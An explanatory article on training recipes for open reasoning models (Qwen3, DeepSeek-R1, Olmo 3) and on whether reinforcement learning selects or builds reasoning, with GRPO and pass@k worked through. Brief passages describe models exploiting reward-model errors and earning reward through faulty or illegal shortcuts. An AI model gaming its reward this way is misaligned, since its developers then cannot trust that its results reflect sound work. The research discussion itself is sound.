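# How training recipes shape reasoning in open language models

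## How open reasoning models are trained and how their ability is measured

An open reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working at length before it answers, and whose developer publishes its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The best-known families are DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen, both from China. Others include the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Developers judge these models mainly on mathematics, programming and science questions, because a program can check the answers.

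Models trained in quite different ways often score alike on reasoning tests. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) compare their Olmo 3.1 Think 32B with Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. Olmo scored 80.6% and Qwen 80.8%, although the two models had different pretraining and went through a different series of later training stages. Researchers disagree about where the reasoning ability comes from. Some think reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce. Others think it builds strategies the model lacked, and a third group attributes the long reasoning to the text in the training data.

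A model's training recipe is the sequence of stages, data and objectives that produced it. A lineage is a base model and all the models trained from it. For example, Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3 RL-Zero belong to the same lineage but were trained with different recipes.

### From raw text to a base model

Training starts with next-token prediction. A program cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the text contains tokens $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, training lowers the loss

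$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ stands for the model with weights $\theta$, and $x_{<t}$ for everything before position $t$. The loss falls when the model gives more probability to the token that actually follows.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on about 36 trillion tokens in three stages. The first stage used more than 30 trillion tokens of general text in 119 languages. The second used about 5 trillion tokens with a larger share of science, code, reasoning and synthetic text, and the third used hundreds of billions of tokens of long documents. The training objective was the same in all three. Many developers now call a late stage on selected data mid-training, particularly when the data contain mathematics, code and worked reasoning. A base model is the result of pretraining and any mid-training,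 before anyone tunes it to answer questions.

A base model may already have been trained on a good deal of reasoning. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and "thinking traces" in the 100 billion tokens used for Olmo 3's mid-training. DeepSeek used only web pages and e-books to train its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, but its researchers found that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

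### Learning from written answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, but the developer supplies questions with finished answers, and the model learns to reproduce the answers. For a reasoning model, the answer includes a chain of thought thousands of tokens long, which may include checking a step, going back on it or trying another method. Special markers usually separate the chain of thought from the reply the user sees. A word such as "wait" that the model writes just before reconsidering a step is called a reflection marker.

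Few people write out thousands of tokens of reasoning by hand, so most of the examples come from another model. Distillation means training a student model on the output of a stronger teacher, and in this field it usually means SFT on the teacher's reasoning traces. Developers often filter the traces by rejection sampling, which means drawing several answers to each question and keeping the correct ones. The SFT loss measures how closely the student matches the example, including its phrasing and checking steps, regardless of whether the example is correct.

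SFT on a teacher's traces has a known weakness. During training the student always continues text that the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text, with its own mistakes in it. On-policy distillation closes this gap. The student writes an answer, the teacher runs over the same text and gives its own probabilities for each next token, and training pulls the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The quantity it shrinks is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

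$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)},$$

which sums over every token $v$ in the vocabulary and equals zero when the two distributions agree. This is dense feedback. On a 5,000-token answer the student gets 5,000 comparisons, each over the 151,669 tokens of the Qwen3 vocabulary, while a check of the final answer yields a single number.

Yang and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation on Qwen3-8B. Both runs started from the same checkpoint, which had already learned from teacher outputs, and used only mathematics and code questions. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 55.0% to 67.6% with reinforcement learning and to 74.4% with distillation. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU-hours and distillation took 1,800. The 1,800 hours do not include training the teacher, so the comparison favours distillation where a much stronger teacher already exists.

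### Learning from checked answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model learns by writing its own answers rather than copying supplied ones, and a program sets the reward by checking the final result. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a mathematics answer 1 if it matched the reference and 0 if it did not, and they ran code against test cases. They gave equal weight to a second reward for keeping the reasoning inside the required tags. They left out mathematical proofs, which are hard to check automatically, and avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because a model in training tends to find and exploit the reward model's errors. Under this scheme, a faulty argument that ends in the right number earns the full reward.

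Zero RL is RLVR applied to a base model without any SFT first. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made this approach famous. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term in this sense and tests the approach on ten base models of different families and sizes.

Most of these runs use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For a question $q$ the algorithm draws a group of $G$ answers $o_1, \ldots, o_G$ and obtains a reward $r_i$ for each. It then turns each reward into an advantage, a measure of how far the answer beat its own group:

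$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}.$$

Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. Training changes the weights so as to raise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{S_1 + S_2 + \cdots + S_G}{G}\right],$$

$$S_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{ref})\Big),$$

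$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q, o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{old}(o_{i,t}\mid q, o_{i,<t})}.$$

Here $S_i$ is the contribution of answer $i$ averaged over its tokens $t$, $|o_i|$ is the answer's length in tokens, and $\pi_{old}$ is the copy of the model that wrote the answers. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ therefore starts at 1 and measures how much more or less likely the token has since become. Raising $J$ makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely.

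Clipping limits how far one batch of answers can move the model. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token in a good answer gets no further reinforcement once its probability has risen by 20%. This matters because developers make several updates from each batch. Guo and colleagues generated 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 updates, so by the last update the model already differed from the copy that generated them. In the first reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, they set $\varepsilon$ to 10, which lets a token's probability grow to 11 times its starting value before the limit applies. They found that a low value removed the learning signal for many tokens and that a high one risked instability. The last term, with weight $\beta$, keeps the model near a reference copy $\pi_{ref}$. DeepSeek set $\beta$ to 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* but only 0.001 for R1-Zero, a much weaker constraint.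 For R1-Zero, it also replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps.

In a group of eight answers of which two are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct answer gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The eight advantages sum to zero. (Software that computes the sample standard deviation, dividing by seven instead of eight, gives 1.62 and −0.54.) If a share $p$ of the group is correct, a correct answer gets $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and a wrong one gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. A single correct answer among eight therefore gets +2.65, and a single wrong answer among eight gets −2.65. Dividing by the standard deviation gives these lopsided groups extra weight.

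When all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no training signal. GRPO can therefore only train the model on questions it sometimes, but not always, gets right. This fits how Yang and colleagues chose the 3,995 questions for Qwen3's reasoning stage. They wanted questions that were as hard as possible but still learnable for the model at that point.

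Dividing by the answer's length, $|o_i|$, gives each answer the same total weight, so a token in a 1,000-token answer counts ten times as much as one in a 10,000-token answer. A long wrong answer is therefore penalized less per token than a short one.

GRPO simplifies an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO compares an answer's reward with the prediction of a second network, the value model, which is usually about as large as the model being trained. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods, this cuts the number of models in memory from three to two. Guo and colleagues also point out that the final reward is hard to predict in long reasoning, because the value model must predict it from a partial answer that the model may later revise.

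PPO is still a workable choice. Guo and colleagues found that PPO did much worse than GRPO on a mathematics benchmark when the setting $\lambda$ was at a common default of 0.95, but came close to it with $\lambda = 1$. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) describes a zero RL run using PPO with $\lambda = 1$, simple rule-based rewards and no KL term, in which answer length and accuracy grew much as they had for R1-Zero.

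The name GRPO also covers several formulas, so two models "trained with GRPO" may have had different objectives. The equation in the DeepSeek-R1 report compares the probabilities of whole answers and does not divide by length. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) keeps the divisions by answer length and by the standard deviation of the rewards, but drops the KL term.

### The recipes behind the main models

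The recipes for most of the models below come from the developers' own reports. QwQ-32B is a partial exception because Qwen's post on the model describes only a "cold-start checkpoint" followed by reinforcement learning on outcome-based rewards. A cold start is a small round of SFT that gives the model a usable style of reasoning before reinforcement learning begins. The gpt-oss entry is the least detailed and follows an outside account, *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025). For Olmo 3's training data, the table also draws on *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026). The table also refers to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse.

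| Model | Starting point | Stages, in order | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3-Base | GRPO only (zero RL) | Guo and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | SFT on thousands of cold-start examples; GRPO; SFT on about 800,000 samples; RL with mixed rewards | Guo and colleagues |
| R1-Distill, six models from 1.5B to 70B | Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math and Llama 3 models | SFT on the same 800,000 samples; no RL | Guo and colleagues |
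| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | PPO only (zero RL) | *Open-Reasoner-Zero* |
| QwQ-32B | Cold-start checkpoint | RL on outcome-based rewards | Qwen |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B and Qwen3-32B | Their own Qwen3 base models | SFT on long chains of thought; GRPO; SFT mixing long and direct answers; general RL | Yang and colleagues |
| Qwen3 0.6B to 14B, and 30B-A3B | Their own Qwen3 base models | SFT on teacher outputs; on-policy distillation; no RL | Yang and colleagues |
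| Olmo 3 Think, 7B and 32B | Olmo 3 Base | SFT (for the 7B, about 2.3 million traces); DPO; RLVR | Ettinger and colleagues; Karouzos and colleagues |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero, 7B | Olmo 3 Base | RLVR only (zero RL), in separate versions for mathematics, code, instruction following and a mix | Ettinger and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI's own model | SFT and RL, including training to reason about safety policies | Yamaguchi and colleagues |

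(B stands for billions of parameters. In a name such as 235B-A22B, the second figure is the number of parameters active for each token.)

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, sampling 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek developed R1 to address these problems. To make R1's cold-start examples, DeepSeek sampled solutions from R1-Zero, kept those that were correct and readable, and had people and DeepSeek-V3, its ordinary chat model, rewrite them in a conversational style.

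The AIME score was 59.0% after the cold start, well below R1-Zero's, then rose to 74.0% after the first reinforcement learning stage, 78.1% after the large SFT round and 79.8% at the end. According to the settings that Guo and colleagues report, the large SFT round started again from DeepSeek-V3-Base rather than from the previous checkpoint. The first reinforcement learning stage therefore influenced the final R1 only through the text it produced.

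DeepSeek trained the R1-Distill models on the same 800,000 samples. About 600,000 are reasoning traces from the checkpoint after R1's first reinforcement learning stage, so the usual description of these models as students of R1 is roughly right. The other 200,000 cover writing, factual questions and similar tasks, and some are reused from DeepSeek-V3's training set. Comparing the six model sizes also means comparing different starting models. The 1.5B and 7B Qwen models started from bases specialised in mathematics, the 14B and 32B from general bases, and the 70B Llama from a model that Meta had already tuned to follow instructions.

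One pair of models in DeepSeek's experiments shares a base, Qwen2.5-32B. More than 10,000 steps of zero RL produced a model that scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, and SFT on the 800,000 samples produced one that scored 72.6%. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* later beat that zero RL result from the same base in a tenth of the steps, so part of the gap is due to DeepSeek's run falling short of what zero RL can do at that size.

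Model families that look unrelated can also be trained on text from the same model. Alibaba used QwQ-32B to generate candidate solutions for Qwen3's cold start, and the Allen Institute took Olmo 3 Think's reasoning traces from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Olmo 3 Think and Qwen3-32B, which have nearly identical AIME scores, therefore both learned from text generated by QwQ-32B, although their base models are separate. The smaller Qwen3 models had Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B as teachers. Qwen3-8B learned to match the token probabilities of a model trained with reinforcement learning, but had no reinforcement learning of its own.

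Outside researchers can check what Olmo 3's base model was trained on before reinforcement learning began, because the Allen Institute publishes the training data and intermediate checkpoints as well as the final weights. For RL-Zero, Ettinger and colleagues also removed overlaps between the reinforcement learning questions and the earlier training data.

By late 2026 newer families lead among open models, including Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and 3.8, DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron, and their recipes may not match the ones in the table. Alibaba had already changed its own recipe by the end of 2025. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes models for images and text that each go through SFT, then distillation from a stronger teacher on text alone, then reinforcement learning. Experiments in 2026 also apply distillation to models that have already finished their training. *On-Policy Delta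 Distillation* (2026), for example, reports further on-policy distillation of Qwen3 models with 1.7B to 8B parameters and of a small Google Gemma 4 model. When a later paper names a released model, the version it examines may therefore have had further training.

### Measuring ability: accuracy and pass@k

A reasoning model samples its answers at random, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Developers therefore draw many answers and average the results. For AIME, both DeepSeek and Alibaba draw 64 answers to each question and report the share that are correct, a measure of accuracy called pass@1. DeepSeek decided against always choosing the most probable token because this made long answers repetitive and scores varied a good deal between checkpoints.

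Pass@k is a more lenient measure: the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. It can differ widely from single-attempt accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3 Base got 56% right on a single attempt and Olmo 3 Think got 93%. With 16 attempts per question, all the Olmo models they tested solved between 94% and 97%.

To estimate pass@k for one question, a tester draws $n$ answers, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, and counts the $c$ correct ones. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to pick $k$ answers from the $n$, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of those picks contain no correct answer. The estimate is the share of picks that contain at least one:

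$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

If a model generates $n = 10$ answers to a question and $c = 2$ are correct, there are 252 ways to pick $k = 5$ of them, and 56 of those include neither correct answer. The estimated chance of picking at least one correct answer, called pass@$k$, is $1 - 56/252 \approx 0.78$. For $k = 1$ the estimate reduces to $c/n$, here 0.2. The benchmark score is the average estimate over all questions.

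The formula above is unbiased because each pick of $k$ answers is a random sample of $k$, so the average over picks is right in expectation whatever the model's true success rate. A more obvious method, computing $1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$ from the observed success rate of 0.2, gives estimates that are too low on average because it treats a rate measured on ten answers as exact.

Researchers use pass@1 and pass@k together to describe what a training stage did. Sharpening raises pass@1 but leaves pass@k at large $k$ unchanged or lower, while expansion raises both. The Qwen3-8B experiment appears to show an example of each. Reinforcement learning raised AIME 2024 accuracy from 55.0% to 67.6% but left pass@64 at 90.0%, while on-policy distillation raised pass@64 to 93.3%. But each year's AIME has only thirty questions, so distillation's gain in pass@64 amounts to one more question solved, as does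 its gain from 83.3% to 86.7% on AIME 2025. This is weak evidence for the larger "exploration space" that Yang and colleagues credit to distillation, and researchers disagree about what pass@k shows about reasoning.

Small test sets also make accuracy unreliable. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tests Qwen3-1.7B-Base after SFT and again after 100 steps of GRPO, with eight answers to each question. During GRPO, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 12.9% to 14.2%, or three more correct answers out of 240, while accuracy on AIME 2026 fell from 12.1% to 11.3%. The format score on AIME 2024 rose from 61.3% to 85.4%, and the average answer shrank from 21,830 tokens to 16,850. GRPO clearly changed how the model wrote, but any change in how many problems it could solve was too small to detect with thirty questions.

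Sampling settings also affect the result. Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and higher values give more varied answers, which can improve pass@k even when they lower accuracy on single attempts. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6 to keep the comparison even, although the recommended value for Olmo 3 Base is 1.0. The lower temperature may understate what the base model can solve in many attempts.

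## The view that reinforcement learning selects answers the base model already gives

On one account, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) only selects among answers the base model already gives. A correct answer that the model never writes earns no reward, so training cannot reinforce it. On this view, RLVR makes rare correct answers common but adds no new ones.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for this view. It contrasts language models with AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from scratch and kept improving. A language model chooses among a vast number of possible texts, nearly all of them nonsense, so a model with no pretraining would almost never earn a reward. Pretraining makes rewards reachable by concentrating the model's answers on plausible text, but Yue and colleagues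 argue that it also limits which answers the model tries during training. An answer far from what the base model usually writes is probably invalid, and training then makes such answers even rarer.

### Why pass@k curves cross

If RLVR only selects, its advantage should shrink as the base model gets more attempts. Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves problem A in 50% of attempts and problem B in 5%. After reinforcement learning it solves A in 95% of attempts and B never. If a model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each independent attempt, the expected score over $N$ problems is

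$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right].$$

| Attempts ($k$) | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| 2 | 42.4% | 49.9% |
| 3 | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| 8 | 66.6% | 50.0% |
| 64 | 98.1% | 50.0% |

The base model overtakes on the third attempt. By 64 attempts it is almost certain to have solved A and has a 96% chance of having solved B, while the trained model still solves only one of the two. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) use the same formula in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* to explain why the curves cross on real tests. They say training pushes some problems towards certain success and others towards failure.

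The curves show only the net result across problems. A model that learned to solve one new problem but lost the ability to solve two others would also fall behind the base model at large $k$. The crossing of the curves therefore doesn't establish that training added nothing, which would require comparing the models problem by problem.

### Base models with many attempts

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B and the 7B, 14B and 32B Qwen2.5 base models with zero RL versions released by Zeng and colleagues. The benchmarks ranged from GSM8K to AIME 2024. They also tested two stronger zero RL models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, on AIME. DAPO-32B was trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. All models received either the prompts used in training or the benchmark's default prompts, without worked examples.

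The trained models led on a single attempt, but the base models caught up when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a test with many physics questions, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at $k = 128$. On AIME 2024, the stronger zero RL models began with a lead of nearly 30 points but lost it. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern on programming problems and on mathematics questions with images, although the starting models in those two areas already had some fine-tuning because zero RL tends to be unstable there.

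The problem-by-problem comparison supports the selection view more directly. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its zero RL version solved 19, all among those 23. In a block of about fifty programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had not solved.

Yue and colleagues also measured the perplexity of the trained model's answers under the base model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so it is low when a model assigns high probability to a text's tokens. The trained model's answers had about the same perplexity as the base model's own most typical answers. The comparison covers only two AIME problems, with 16 answers from each model. An average over tokens can also hide an unlikely step that decides the outcome. Replacing one near-certain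 token in a 1,000-token answer with a token of probability 1 in 1,000 raises perplexity by only 0.7%.

In their own runs, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection, and held out another 821.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
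| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Longer training kept raising accuracy and lowering pass@256. Less varied output explains part of the drop in pass@256. When Yue and colleagues raised the sampling temperature of a zero RL model until its output was as varied as the base model's, its pass@k improved a little but stayed below the base model's.

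The results are less uniform than Yue and colleagues' summary that base models are consistently ahead at large $k$. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, all six reinforcement learning algorithms they compared finished between one and six problems above the base model at $k = 256$. Base accuracy was 96.2%, which left little room for a difference in either direction. GRPO fell below the base model on this test only with longer training.

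Yue and colleagues treat the base model's pass@256 as a ceiling for what selection could achieve on one attempt. All six reinforcement learning algorithms scored more than 40 points below it on the held-out problems, so even on the selection view, current methods leave much of the base model's ability unused. In contrast, DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was distilled from a stronger model's text, scored above its own base model at every $k$ tested. This fits the idea that new reasoning has to come from outside the model's own samples.

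### The objection from lucky guesses

With enough attempts, a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform random guessing would solve about 64% of the problems at $k = 1024$. No language model guesses uniformly, but the figure shows that one correct answer among so many attempts may be weak evidence of sound reasoning.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes CoT-Pass@K, which is calculated like pass@k but counts a correct answer only if its chain of thought is also accurate and complete. Wen and colleagues compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with the trained model DAPO-32B, a pair that Yue and colleagues had also tested. An 8B distilled reasoning model judged each chain several times. The base model again caught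 up on ordinary pass@k, but on CoT-Pass@K the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every $K$ up to 1,024. The two models differed little on MATH500 and on AMC23, an easier competition set, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

They also explain how a reward for final answers can improve reasoning. Let $p_c$ be the share of answers with a sound chain, $\alpha$ the chance that a sound chain ends in the right answer, and $\beta$ the same chance for an unsound one. For a large group of answers, the average GRPO advantages are

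$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{(sound)}, \qquad \frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{(unsound)},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With $p_c = 0.1$, $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.2$, a sound chain gets +1.42 on average and an unsound one −0.16. Sound chains become more common as long as they succeed more often than unsound ones. Wen and colleagues accept that this condition can fail, for instance when a base model has a bad habit that happens to produce right answers.

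This argument is compatible with the selection view. The formula describes how training makes existing sound chains more frequent, and if $p_c$ is zero there is no sound chain to reinforce. Wang and colleagues list the work of Wen and colleagues among the evidence for selection. The dispute is about whether base models really solve the hard problems that count as solved under pass@k.

Yue and colleagues had already checked for guessing by reading the models' reasoning chains. They took problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts and read every chain that led to a correct answer. On GSM8K, the base model had 25 such problems and produced at least one correct chain for 24. The trained model also had 25 and produced a correct chain for 23. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that a model could occasionally answer without any working, which left 18. The base model produced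 a correct chain for five of six hard problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. The pass@k curves on the 18 problems showed the earlier pattern. Programming tests give separate support, because a program that passes a full set of unit tests is unlikely to be a guess.

One of the chains of thought that Yue and colleagues print as correct shows how hard such chains can be to judge. The problem asks how many of 900 residents own all four of certain items. The base model sets up the right equation, but it gets 1,924 instead of 2,024 when it adds the four ownership totals, and then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the answer, 73, is right. A strict judge would fail this chain, although the method is sound.

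CoT-Pass@K has a similar weakness at large $K$, because more attempts give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If 1% of a model's answers are correct but rest on faulty reasoning, and the judge wrongly accepts 5% of those, the model has about a 40% chance of at least one false success in 1,024 attempts. Wen and colleagues reduce this risk by combining repeated judgements, and the trained model kept its AIME lead even when an answer counted only if every judgement was favourable. Requiring complete chains may still penalise a base model that skips steps. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, add that a written chain may not match the computation that produced the answer, and they treat such scores as evidence only about behaviour.

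Guessing probably inflates the base model's results on AIME, but it doesn't explain the programming results well. The size of its effect on AIME is still unclear, because the hand checks cover about a dozen hard problems and the automated check covers one main pair of models.

### Amplifying one pattern from a known mixture

Most base models are released with little information about their training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether an answer pattern was there before reinforcement learning. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on known mixtures of mathematical text. The mixtures included up to three sets of worked solutions, each in a recognisable format. The solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 are written as code, in different styles, and those in OpenMathInstruct2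 are in ordinary language. Zhao and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning on GSM8K questions and tracked which format the models used.

A 150M model trained on all three sets switched almost entirely to the TinyGSM format within one pass over the questions. Its accuracy rose most during the switch, but its pass@64 was slightly lower by the end of training. A stronger KL penalty, which keeps the model closer to its starting point, preserved some ordinary-language answers. Final accuracy was about the same and pass@64 stayed steady, so the drop at large $k$ was avoidable in this setting.

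Reinforcement learning amplified a format from pretraining each time, but neither frequency nor accuracy alone determined which one. A simple selection account would therefore not always predict the format that took over. One 150M model began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in TinyGSM's, and it switched to TinyGSM's. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the starting shares were similar, but the model moved to the OpenMathInstruct1 format even though its TinyGSM answers were more accurate, and overall accuracy fell. The 1B model trained on all three sets moved to ordinary language, which it had used least at the start.

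The gains also went beyond choosing a format, since a 150M model pretrained on TinyGSM alone still improved. The 1B model trained on all three sets rose from 33.4% to 43.8% on MATH500 after reinforcement learning on only the easier GSM8K questions. Both OpenMathInstruct sets include solutions to problems like those in MATH500, so the model may have become more reliable at solving kinds of problems it had already seen. These models are small by current standards and write short solutions rather than long chains of thought.

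### Probability zero and never seen

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, state the selection view as a theorem. The base model gives answer $y$ to question $x$ with probability $q(y \mid x)$, and its support is the set of correct answers for which this probability is above zero. A model trained only on its own samples cannot reinforce an answer outside this set. The support after RLVR therefore lies within the base model's support, and as $k$ grows without limit, the trained model's pass@k cannot exceed the base model's.

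As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, real language models do not meet the theorem's condition. The softmax function, which turns a model's raw scores into probabilities, gives every token a probability above zero, so any finite answer is possible and the theorem's ceiling on pass@k is 100%. Sampling settings can still create exact zeros in testing. The Yue and Wu teams both used a top-p setting of 0.95, which drops the least likely tokens at each step, so an answer that needs a dropped token cannot appear in any number of samples.

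Wu and colleagues therefore replace zero with a small threshold, such as 1 in 10,000, below which training is unlikely to come across an answer. They compared several RL-trained models with their starting points, drawing up to 8,192 answers per mathematics question and up to 2,048 for other tasks. Nvidia's ProRL-1.5B and its starting model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, both solved the same 2,400 questions. The starting model alone solved another 163, and the trained model alone solved another 36. In every pair, the trained model lost more questions than it gained, but most of the starting models had already been through SFT, which may affect how much reinforcement learning narrows a model. Some of the gains and losses are also due to chance, since a model that rarely solves a question may solve it in one set of samples and not in the next.

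Selection by itself should not cause losses at all. Wu and colleagues show that ideal reweighting, which multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor relative to the wrong ones, never lowers expected pass@k. If the factor is $m$ and the base model succeeds with probability $c$, the new success rate is

$$\frac{mc}{1-c+mc}.$$

In the two-problem example, $m = 19$ raises problem A from 50% to 95%. The same factor would raise B from 5% to 50%, so B's fall to zero must come from how training works in practice. With eight answers per question, a problem the model solves 5% of the time yields no correct answer in 66% of groups, and GRPO gets no training signal from those groups. Meanwhile, updates for other problems change the same weights. Wang and colleagues point out that the training objective is the average reward, so a large gain on common problems can outweigh the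 loss of a rare one.

The number of samples also limits what a tester can conclude about the base model. Wu and colleagues found that R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B solved none of a set of dice puzzles within four attempts per puzzle, 32% within 128 and all of them within 8,192. If a model fails a problem 128 times in a row, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 2.3%. After 8,192 failures it is about 0.04%, so the tester still cannot rule out a success rate above zero.

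This matters most for problems with several steps. Wang and colleagues consider a task with five independent steps, each of which the base model gets right 30% of the time. It completes all five in $0.3^5 \approx 0.24\%$ of attempts, so it has a 73% chance of failing 128 times in a row. If reinforcement learning raises each step to 70%, the model completes the task in $0.7^5 \approx 16.8\%$ of attempts. Wang and colleagues count this as a new capability because the base model could not solve the task within any practical number of attempts. Controlled experiments have found trained models solving tasks of this kind. Under the support argument, this is still selection because the base model already had a small probability of producing the complete answer.

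## The view that reinforcement learning builds strategies the base model lacked

On the opposing account, an ability counts as new if the base model cannot show it in any feasible number of attempts. A model that picked tokens at random would also have a tiny chance of writing any given proof, but nobody would say it could prove theorems. The base model can carry out the single steps of a solution with varying reliability, and RLVR assembles them into procedures.

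This can happen even if the base model practically never solves the hardest problems, because each round of training samples answers from the latest version of the model. In the five-step example from Wang and colleagues, with a 30% chance of getting each step right, only about 2% of groups of eight answers contain a full solution, so GRPO almost never learns from the problem. If training on shorter problems raises the chance to 50% per step, 22% of groups contain one. Training on easier problems thus lets the model start learning from harder ones, and a long run could produce a model very different from the base model.

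### Compressed steps in an artificial grammar

The most closely controlled evidence comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They pretrained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on an artificial language, so they knew everything in its training data. The language has 20 letters, and each letter can expand into any of up to three fixed strings. For example, *a* can become *qs*, *q* can become *nd*, and *s* can become *iq*. A contraction applies a rule backwards, for example by replacing *nd* with *q*. The pretraining text consisted of random chains of these moves, one move per line, with no goal.

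For reinforcement learning, the researchers gave the model a long word to reduce to a target letter. For example, the model could reduce *ndiq* to *a* through single contractions, *ndiq → qiq → qs → a*. The reward was 1 if each line continued from the word that ended the previous line and the last line reached the target, and 0 otherwise. The reward program did not check whether the rewrites obeyed the grammar, so an illegal shortcut to the target also earned full reward.

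Answers could not exceed 256 tokens, which leaves enough room to write out contractions one at a time only at the easiest of the five difficulty levels. At the other four, the model has to compress its work. It can go from *ndiq* straight to *qs*, which performs two separate contractions in one line, or from *nds* straight to *a*, which skips the intermediate word *qs*. The pretraining text contained neither kind of step.

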